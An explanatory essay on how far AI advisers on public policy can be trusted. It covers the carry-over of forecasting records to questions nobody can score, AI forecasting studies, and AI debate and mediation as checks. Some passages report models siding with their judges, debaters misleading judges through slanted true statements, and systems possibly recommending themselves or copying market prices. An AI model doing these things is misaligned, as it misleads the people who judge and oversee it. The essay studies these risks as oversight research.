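How an answer divides a question can favour one formulation of the problem, as with the two plans for reducing poverty. Hoppe (2017), in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*, says splitting large problems into smaller ones is unavoidable, and can be easy when nobody disputes the principle. In 2002, for example, the Dutch government decided to cut the administrative costs of its rules by a quarter. The housing ministry calculated that its own rules cost people and firms €1,765 million a year, set a target of saving €505 million, and divided the work among teams for its various laws.

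Car traffic is more contentious, and Hoppe describes three ways to divide the problem into parts. People with a green outlook think there is too much demand for travel, so they ask how to stop it growing and how to spread it over time and space. Those who favour technical solutions ask what could replace the car and what new infrastructure to build. People who stress individual choice ask where to add roads, and whether to charge by the mile instead of taxing all drivers alike.

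Hoppe recommends comparing the competing divisions side by side to expose the assumptions behind each. Before checking anything, a user can do some of this by asking an AI system to divide the question as an environmentalist, an engineer and a motorist would. Hoppe suggests that his six sub-questions "cover all bases", but none of them asks who should bear the cost, the issue New Yorkers took to court. He also advises policy designers to spend between a third and half of their time finding and defining the right problem. A user who accepts an AI system's list of sub-questions and checks only the figures has left the system to find and define the problem.

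## Whether a good record on scored questions carries over to unscored ones

A New Yorker who has checked every figure in an AI system's case for the congestion charge still has to decide whether to trust the rest, such as its forecast of revenue in 2031 or its choice of sub-questions. If the system has predicted elections, prices and experimental results well, they may decide to believe it on matters that nobody can score. People trust doctors and lawyers for similar reasons, often rightly.

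Here, a question counts as scored if its answer comes soon enough and is clear enough for somebody to mark the adviser right or wrong. Many policy questions go unscored because the answer comes decades later or depends on what would have happened without the policy.

### What the argument assumes

The argument from a good record works only if four things are true:

1. The record is genuine. The system worked out its answers and did not remember them from its training data or copy them from someone else.
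2. The record comes from a general ability, such as weighing evidence, and not from something that only scored questions offer, such as plentiful data.
3. The unscored question calls for the same ability.
4. The system uses that ability when nobody can mark its answer. Developers can train a system to be right where a program knows the answer, but elsewhere they may be rewarding answers that judges merely like.

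The third assumption fails for pure value judgements, such as whether a city should favour its present tenants over newcomers, because they are not forecasts. At most, the argument supports claims that are true or false but cannot yet be checked. These include much of what a council wants to know about a rent cap.

### How far a perfect record can raise trust

Suppose a council thinks there is a 40% chance that an adviser is good at both kinds of question, a 30% chance that it is good only at scored ones, and a 30% chance that it is good at neither. An adviser who is good at scored questions gets 90% of them right. Any other adviser gets 50%, as a coin would on yes-or-no questions. If the adviser answers n scored questions and gets them all right, Bayes' rule gives

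P(good at both) = (0.4 × 0.9^n) / (0.7 × 0.9^n + 0.3 × 0.5^n).

| Correct answers in a row | Chance that it is good at scored questions | Chance that it is good at unscored ones too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 81% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 57% |

Ten correct answers make it very unlikely that the adviser is good at neither kind of question. They don't help distinguish an adviser who is good at both kinds from one who is good only at scored questions, because the two answer scored questions equally well. The odds stay at their initial 4 to 3 in favor of the first, however long the record grows, so the probability that the adviser is good at unscored questions can never rise above 4/7, or 57%.

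How confident a flawless record on scored questions can make the council that an AI is also good at unscored ones depends on what the council believed beforehand. If it had put 60% on "good at both" and 10% on "good only at scored questions", the record could raise its confidence in "good at both" to at most 86%. With those two numbers swapped, the limit would be 14%. Two councils could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record, and more scored questions of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. They need evidence about whether AIs that are good at scored questions also tend to be good at unscored ones.

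### Predicting the results of experiments

The scored questions closest to public policy are about what an experiment will find. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a cross-section of Americans would respond to each version of the material, and used the difference between versions as its predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, and human forecasters did no better.

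GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments. But according to the version published in a journal in 2026, the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the training cutoff. The predictions also consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which can happen even when the correlation is high. If three campaigns raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A council could use those predictions to pick the best campaign, but it would expect twice the benefit it got.

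Survey experiments mostly record what people say shortly after reading something, while policies have to change what people do. On a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments about a wide range of behaviour. The method had most trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common in public disputes. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the accuracy may be due to results in the model's training data.

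Another weakness could affect how well advice transfers from one city to another. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when patrols work in one kind of neighbourhood but not in another. If newer models share this weakness, they will predict a policy's average effect better than its effect in a particular place, which is what the council there needs to know.

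Simulating survey respondents at all is also disputed, as in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). Simulated people can give realistic answers in the right proportions, yet fail to change them as real people would when a policy changes.

The strongest evidence so far comes from asking models for the effect directly, without simulation. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used the plans that economists register before they run a study. One model wrote forecasting questions from the plans and a second reviewed them, and neither saw the results. Six models then made forecasts without internet access. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its reported cut-off date, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers in 2026. One of the papers studied a ban on phones in schools.

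OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, answered 862 of these questions from 21 papers. Half its forecasts came within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.8 points. Most effects in economics are small, so a forecaster who always predicts a small effect will also seldom miss by much. Vivalt compared Astra with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The rules had mean squared errors, which count large misses more heavily, of 0.040 and 0.035, against 0.021 for Astra. She did not ask human experts the same questions.

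The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that would contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it in 75–83% of cases, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, in 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a user could judge from the width, to some extent, which forecasts to rely on.

To guard against leaked results, Vivalt searched talks, abstracts, CVs and the press for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper that had one. She also required the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, which suggests that this safeguard can catch at least some leaks. Every model still beat the average-effect rule after she dropped up to half of the papers, starting with those it had forecast best, so a few leaked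 papers could not explain the models' advantage.

The sample is more of a concern for the carry-over argument. The models had written 14,103 questions from the economists' plans, and Vivalt could score about a tenth of them. Most of the others had no matching number in the finished papers, and some had a number that she could not put on a common scale or that was for a somewhat different question. She acknowledges that studies with detailed plans may also be easier to forecast. So even in a field with many careful experiments, the record covers only the questions that somebody chose to measure and report.

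### AI systems against expert forecasters

Councils also need to know what will happen outside controlled experiments. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet. As Epoch AI points out, this means the answers cannot be in any system's training data. The systems are compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

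ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. In October 2025 the best language model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and still trailed the superforecasters, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

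Nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those to make the comparison.

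Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected to more than the old baseline. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. It also says that questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo are very different from the ones decision-makers ask.

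An important objection for unscored questions is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026) checked the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August, including the superforecasters, and found none that had beaten the prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Failing to beat a price doesn't prove that a system copied it, because an independent forecaster as good as the market would also fail to beat it. But a system that did copy would be good only at scored questions. It would have nothing to copy when asked how many flats landlords will withdraw over ten years, because nobody runs a market on that.

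Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which it hides the experts' forecasts from the bots so that the bots cannot copy them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap to a probability 0.3% lower. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring 12 points below the professionals.

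AI systems have roughly caught up with expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months. How far that record carries over to unscored questions depends partly on why they caught up. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close, and that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and can base almost every step on how often similar things have happened before.

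If a system's good record comes from counting similar past cases, it should carry over to unscored questions with many precedents. The record gives less reason to trust the system's forecast of what a worldwide slowdown in AI development would do, because there are no similar cases to count.

### Whether training on checkable tasks improves the rest

Researchers can also examine how abilities are related by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model on 5,000 requests each. One copy trained on maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. Another trained on open-ended conversation, with a reward model scoring the replies. They then tested both copies on both kinds of task.

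| Training | Maths test, % correct | AlpacaEval, % of replies preferred | Arena-Hard, % of replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's replies to open-ended requests over those of a reference model. Training on checkable maths produced 45% of the improvement that conversation training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable training did not close the gap, as a model from earlier work, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Conversation training, however, improved maths nearly as much as maths training did.

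This suggests that training on checkable tasks improves performance on open-ended ones, but less than training on open-ended tasks does. However, the open-ended replies were judged by models, and the reward model was trained on the kind of human preferences that such judges are meant to reproduce. Conversation training may have done better partly because it taught the model to write replies that such judges rate highly. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained after they corrected for length and formatting, so those alone don't explain it, but nobody checked whether the preferred replies gave better advice.

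Other experiments avoid judges by testing on a second field where the answers are known. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of real biological studies and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, general models with excellent records elsewhere, rated a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time, because their probabilities were systematically too low.

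Igoe and colleagues then trained a model on two of three fields (drug effects, gene screens and genetic associations) and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, meaning that hypotheses it called 70% likely were true about 70% of the time, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without this ability, for example by saying "30%" every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days, which doesn't help people tell which days will be rainy.

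A policy adviser whose training carried over in this way would express suitable doubt about housing plans without knowing which was best. The result may also overstate how well suitable doubt carries over, because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in each of the three fields. A model that had learned this proportion in two fields could use it in the third, but nobody can tell an adviser what proportion of housing policies work.

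Results from other fields are mixed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to forecast news events and found that its calibration also improved on other kinds of question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals of confidence inside models, when learned in one domain, such as factual recall, did not reliably improve calibration in another, such as mathematics. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on people's responses in past experiments and improved its predictions for studies outside its training data (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). The gains seem most reliable when the new questions resemble the old ones.

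Even well-designed experiments of this kind cannot test whether an ability carries over to questions that nobody can score, because researchers have to score the second set of questions to measure the result. Those questions are unscored only in the sense that the model isn't given the scores. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* leaves out long written forecasts, the form in which a council would usually receive advice, because it is unclear how to grade them.

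### Gooen's case for trusting AI judgement

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for estimation and decision analysis, thinks people underrate what AI could do for high-level strategy. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he responds to the objection that AI gets good only at tasks with clear right answers, such as coding and mathematics. He replies that programming also has parts nobody can verify perfectly, and that models have improved at those too. He also thinks people can assess strategic work by several methods, some stronger than others. When a reader doubted that anyone could become confident enough in answers so hard to test, Gooen agreed that testing is difficult but said people should be about equally suspicious of most human experts, many of whom, if prominent, he expects to refuse testing.

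Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an adviser who is good at both kinds of question passes a certain test 60% of the time, and one who is good only at scored questions passes it 40% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that an adviser is good at both by 1.5. Passing four independent tests like this would raise the council's confidence from 57% to 87%. If an adviser could pass all four simply by writing persuasively, they would count as one test, and the council's confidence would rise to only 67%. Model judges tend to miss the same flaws, so a council should not count several of them as independent tests.

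Gooen's comparison with human experts is fair when a council has to choose between a human adviser and an AI system, since it will have to trust one of them on matters it can't check. But the comparison only gives the council a reason to trust human experts less, not a reason to trust AI more. A person's record may also be a better guide to the rest of their work than an AI system's, because people have long experience of which human abilities go together. We have much less experience of AI systems, and the biology results show that a very capable model can be badly calibrated in a field where people might have expected it to do well.

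Gooen recommends starting with systems about twice as effective as the best human intellectuals, instead of jumping to far stronger ones, and using their advice to decide on the next step. This works if people notice when the system goes wrong, and some researchers who share his hopes for such tools doubt that people always will. Developers can improve a forecasting tool by comparing its forecasts with events, but they have no such standard for a tool that clarifies concepts, because people find it hard to tell a real clarification from a merely satisfying one. These researchers expect the general good sense of the underlying models to make such tools fairly useful. But if developers push for much better performance against a flawed measure of quality, the tools could start to mislead people in ways they can't detect. AI judges might supply the missing standard, but it is unclear whether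 their own errors would shrink or grow with each round of training.

The same researchers worry that trust will sustain itself, because people adopt tools they trust and see widely used tools as trustworthy. A mediocre system that arrived early could keep its position, especially if it recommended itself over its rivals when users asked. A good forecasting record makes this more likely, because it could attract many users who then consult the system about everything. A run of bad forecasts would eventually drive users away, but bad answers to unscored questions would not.

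They suggest opening such systems to outside audits, so that people who disagree about a tool can examine how it reached its answers. An audit might reveal that a system copied a market price or favoured its developer, but it could not show that a prediction for 2050 was right.

### Evidence that would move the ceiling

Questions that can be scored only after many years would help most, because they are the scorable questions most like unscored ones. Suppose an adviser who is good at both quickly scored and unscored questions gets 70% of these right, and one who is good only at quickly scored questions gets 50%. If the adviser gets eight out of ten right, the council's confidence that the adviser is good at both rises from 57% to 88%. If the adviser gets five right, it falls to 36%. The council would learn more from ten of these questions than from another thousand quickly scored ones.

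A model will be obsolete long before its ten-year forecasts can be scored. Researchers could avoid this problem by training models only on text from before a certain date and asking them about what happened later. A model with a 2005 cutoff, for example, could predict how Stockholm's congestion charge would affect traffic by 2011. It would have less text to learn from than a current model, and the researchers would have to make sure that the text included nothing written after the cutoff, but they could score its forecasts the same day.

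Forecasts over shorter periods can show how fast accuracy declines as the period lengthens. If a system clearly beats simple rules at one month and one year but only matches them at five years, its twenty-year forecasts deserve little weight. If its advantage barely shrinks, it is more reasonable to trust it a little beyond the periods on which it has been scored. Researchers could run a similar test across fields by training a system on experiments in education and health and testing it on housing.

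To test whether a system does as well when nothing indicates that it will be scored, researchers who hold unpublished results could ask it for ordinary policy advice on the subject, without mentioning a forecast, and check whether the advice fits the results as well as an explicit forecast does. A worse fit would suggest that the record overstates how good the system's everyday advice is.

Questions that are scored late still differ from the hardest unscored ones, because someone has to specify an outcome and a date in advance, which means choosing a formulation of the problem. A city could ask many questions about poverty, such as "Will fewer than 10% of the city's children live below the poverty line in 2040?", and an adviser who answers that one well may still be poor at deciding which to ask.

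## Argument as a substitute for a test

Rittel thought that the people a plan affects should decide by argument which questions to ask. Rittel and Webber called for a "second generation" of planning methods that treat planning as an "argumentative process". The participants start without agreeing on what the problem is, criticise each other's judgements, and together gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution.

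AI researchers have developed a related method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In several experiments, this method has helped people judge factual claims. It can also narrow a dispute about values, but what remains has no answer that every judge must accept.

### Rittel's system for recording arguments

Rittel based his case for argument on what he called the "symmetry of ignorance". Everyone involved in a wicked problem knows only part of what matters, so nobody can claim that their ignorance counts for less than other people's. A traffic engineer knows how many cars a road can carry, and a resident knows where children cross it. The planner needs both, and neither can overrule the other about what the road is for.

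Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, described a way to keep track of such arguments, the issue-based information system, or IBIS. An issue is a disputed question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or attacks a position. The record also includes questions of fact, which somebody can look up or investigate. A council's record on rents might begin like this:

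- Issue: Should the council cap rents?
  - Position: Yes.
    - Argument for: Present tenants could afford to stay.
    - Argument against: Landlords would withdraw flats from the market.
  - Position: No, it should pay a housing allowance.
    - Argument for: This also helps people who are still looking for a home.
    - Argument against: Landlords could raise rents and keep part of the money.
- Question of fact: How many flats did landlords withdraw in cities that capped rents?
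- Issue: Should present tenants come before newcomers?

The council can see from the record that one objection to the cap depends on something it can investigate, and that the last issue is about values. Anyone who thinks the council is asking the wrong question can add another issue. But the council cannot tell from the record which position is right or when the list is complete.

According to the abstract posted online by the CogNexus Institute, government agencies were trying out three manual versions, and Kunz and Rittel were preparing a computer version. The system proved cumbersome, probably in part because somebody has to sort every remark while people are still talking, and most of the benefit goes to those who read the record later. It had more influence on computer science, where it started a field called design rationale, the study of how to record the reasons behind a design.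 The field had produced more than 1,000 papers by 2007, though that doesn't show that anyone's plans improved.

An AI system can now sort a debate into issues, positions and arguments in seconds, so a user can ask for these instead of a recommendation. Rittel would probably have preferred this. He dismissed the knowledge stored in the expert systems of his day as "freeze-dried prejudices" and thought a computer should work like his eyeglasses, which helped him see without seeing for him. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system that sorts a debate also chooses which issues to include.

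### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which one won. If developers reward the winner, the models should learn to give answers that withstand criticism. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and answers the judge's questions.

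The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose two models disagree about the total of a city budget with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to check only one entry. Each model states a subtotal for each half of the budget. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, which they then split in the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single entry, and the judge compares it with the invoice. A model that lied about the total must lie about at least one half at every stage, so an honest opponent can always lead the judge to a false entry.

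Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state the general condition. With two rounds, y is the correct answer to the question x if

∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂: v(x, p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂) = y.

In words, the defender can open with an argument p₁ and, whatever the opponent replies (r₁), answer with an argument p₂ that still convinces the judge v after any second reply (r₂). The judge only has to follow one exchange, although the condition covers every exchange that could have taken place. In theory, this lets a judge settle much harder questions than they could alone.

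### The step that fails when values differ

In the budget example, the judge can settle the last step by checking an invoice. Suppose two models debate the rent cap and come to agree on every forecast, including that the cap would keep 400 families in their homes and leave 300 newcomers without a flat. The only question left is whether keeping a family in its home matters more than finding one for a newcomer. No document can settle that, so the judge has to rely on their own values. A tenant may decide for the cap and a home seeker against it, even if both followed the debate perfectly.

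The formula has the same limit, because the correct answer depends on v. Lechner and colleagues define their terms so that each valid judge corresponds to exactly one set of correct answers. If the tenant and the home seeker are different judges, the same debate has a different correct answer for each. At most, the debate can show what each of them would conclude after hearing the best arguments on both sides. That is worth knowing, but a model trained on the tenant's verdicts would learn the tenant's answers.

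In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They first established which answer each of four models consistently gave. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they defended their original view, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite view as better. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

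None of these questions had an accepted correct answer, so nobody could calculate how often the judge was right. The experiment could only measure which side won, and that depended partly on who spoke last. A user who stages a debate between models can reduce these effects by assigning the sides, keeping their own opinion out of the request, and having both models write before either sees the other's argument.

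AI debate also leaves out argument about what the question is, which Rittel cared about most. Rittel's participants could keep arguing about this, but in AI debate the researcher fixes the question and the two answers before the debate starts. If two models debate a rent cap against a housing allowance, for example, neither has to mention public housing.

### How debate performed with factual questions

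The first experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used questions with known answers. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) think this suggests that part of the early gain came from debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from better checking.

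Consultancy was also easy to beat, because researchers usually told the consultant to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge who always believed such a consultant would score 50%. A real AI system gives its own best answer, which is usually right more often than that.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made the comparison harder. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told them that the model was right most of the time. Everyone could question the model, but half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which were much shorter than a full debate. Those who read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, on three of each person's four questions. Reading both sides did improve accuracy on the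 questions the model got wrong.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested a different kind of help. They asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any one of the model's claims. Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 others.

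Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The sceptics improved with both methods, and the 4.7-point difference between the two could be chance.

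In the consultancies, a single confident adviser who argued against a judge's correct answer got the judge to abandon it about half the time. Judges' stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the people in each condition started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy made no significant difference to accuracy.

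| Study | Questions | How often the single adviser was right | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 50% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Law, medicine, Lojban | 75% | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Science and technology | 50% | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

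(The 55% is the starting accuracy of both groups together.)

Debate clearly helped in the two studies where the single adviser was wrong half the time. Where the adviser was usually right, hearing both sides helped mainly on the questions the adviser got wrong. Users don't know in advance which questions those are, so asking for both sides gives them some protection against wrong advice. However, people in the 2026 study still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time.

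Results for AI judges vary more. When researchers had not instilled a belief in the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their version of debate, one model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They compared this with a consultant that was free to defend its own answer. Debate improved the judge's score by 7–16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds. Five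 pairs are too few to establish a rule, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for questions whose answers a program cannot check.

### When honest arguments mislead

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still leave the judge with a distorted view. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), an opponent can successfully challenge a debater's estimate only if it is off by more than a set amount. The debater can therefore shift each estimate slightly in the same direction and still win. Each shift conveys a little information about some other matter, which can add up to a lot over many rounds.

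A debater can also mislead a judge by choosing among true statements. Suppose a model correctly argues that a rent cap would reduce evictions, and illustrates every point with a landlord who mistreated tenants. The judge reaches the right verdict on evictions, but may also conclude that most landlords behave this way and support a new tax on them. The opponent has no false statement to expose. Holland and colleagues suggest that opponents should also look for slants that persist across rounds, which would leave debaters less room to mislead but give the judge more work. Their result is mathematical and measures what a transcript conveys, so it doesn't show how far people would be misled.

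Judges' mistakes can also have large effects when developers use debate for training. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes under a perfect judge can make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, wrong labels roughly add to the learner's mistakes rather than multiply them.

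Most users talk to one model and never stage a debate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when questioning one model can justify accepting its claim. The user makes a series of checks, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies, so a question that only asks for clarification does not count as evidence.

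If each check exposes a false claim at least half the time and the user makes no mistakes, a false claim survives five checks at most 3% of the time (1/2⁵). But each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the user carries out 95% of checks correctly and the model always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five.

Someone reading a housing plan can look up a random sample of its references, with a known chance of exposing false ones. They can't check the claim that the plan is fair in this way, because no question has a known chance of exposing unfairness. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value. They also tested a related procedure with AI models in place of people, and the answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

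### A machine for finding common ground

Groups that cannot agree on an answer may still find a statement they can all support. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write such statements and published the results in 2024. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for AI mediation in small groups. Members write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of group statements, for example 32, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions.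 The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, found similar results in a representative sample of the British public.

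Later authors have questioned both its aims and its fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never said deliberation should be designed to end in consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimise and how to add up preferences already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a claim of common ground requires guaranteed influence for minorities in every group, which good average results don't provide. The simulated election also combines rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

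Scale is a separate problem. The machine could process opinions from very large groups, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

A statement may also win support by leaving out what people disagree about. Tenants, home seekers and landlords could all endorse "The council should protect tenants while keeping enough flats on the market", but the council would still not know whether to cap rents.

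### Why agreement is weak evidence

A group's agreement is evidence of correctness only if its members tend to be right. Suppose three people judge a claim independently and the majority decides. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, because the wrong answer is more tempting, the majority is right 35% of the time.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people 50 questions about how an AI model had reached its answers. On half the questions, at least half the people chose the same explanation, but that explanation was correct only 40% of the time.

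Discussion among judges does not necessarily make them more accurate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, human judges who discussed a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining independent votes did better, raising group accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When panels of three AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judge in the minority changed its answer in 53.8% of cases, while judges in the majority did so in 5.1%. Discussion did improve accuracy for panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

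Groups of AI models may also agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave models the beliefs that real participants had brought to a card puzzle and let them discuss it. The models reached full agreement much more often than the human groups. Part of the difference was due to people who hadn't joined the discussion, but a substantial gap remained among groups where everyone took part. In one version, the models agreed almost every time, mostly on wrong answers. The study used one puzzle and few models, but it gives a council reason to be careful when a simulated citizens' panel reaches a consensus on rents.

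### What argument can check

Argument works well for exposing contradictions because a judge can notice one without knowing the subject. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of them still got it right. Of those 72, 40 had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. These methods will work less well with better models, which can be consistent and still wrong.

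A critic can also raise objections that the first answer omitted. A user can give the answer to a separate model and ask for the strongest case against it. One good critique may be enough, based on evidence from coding and logic. But different models tend to omit the same options, so people who would live with the policy should be able to add objections too.

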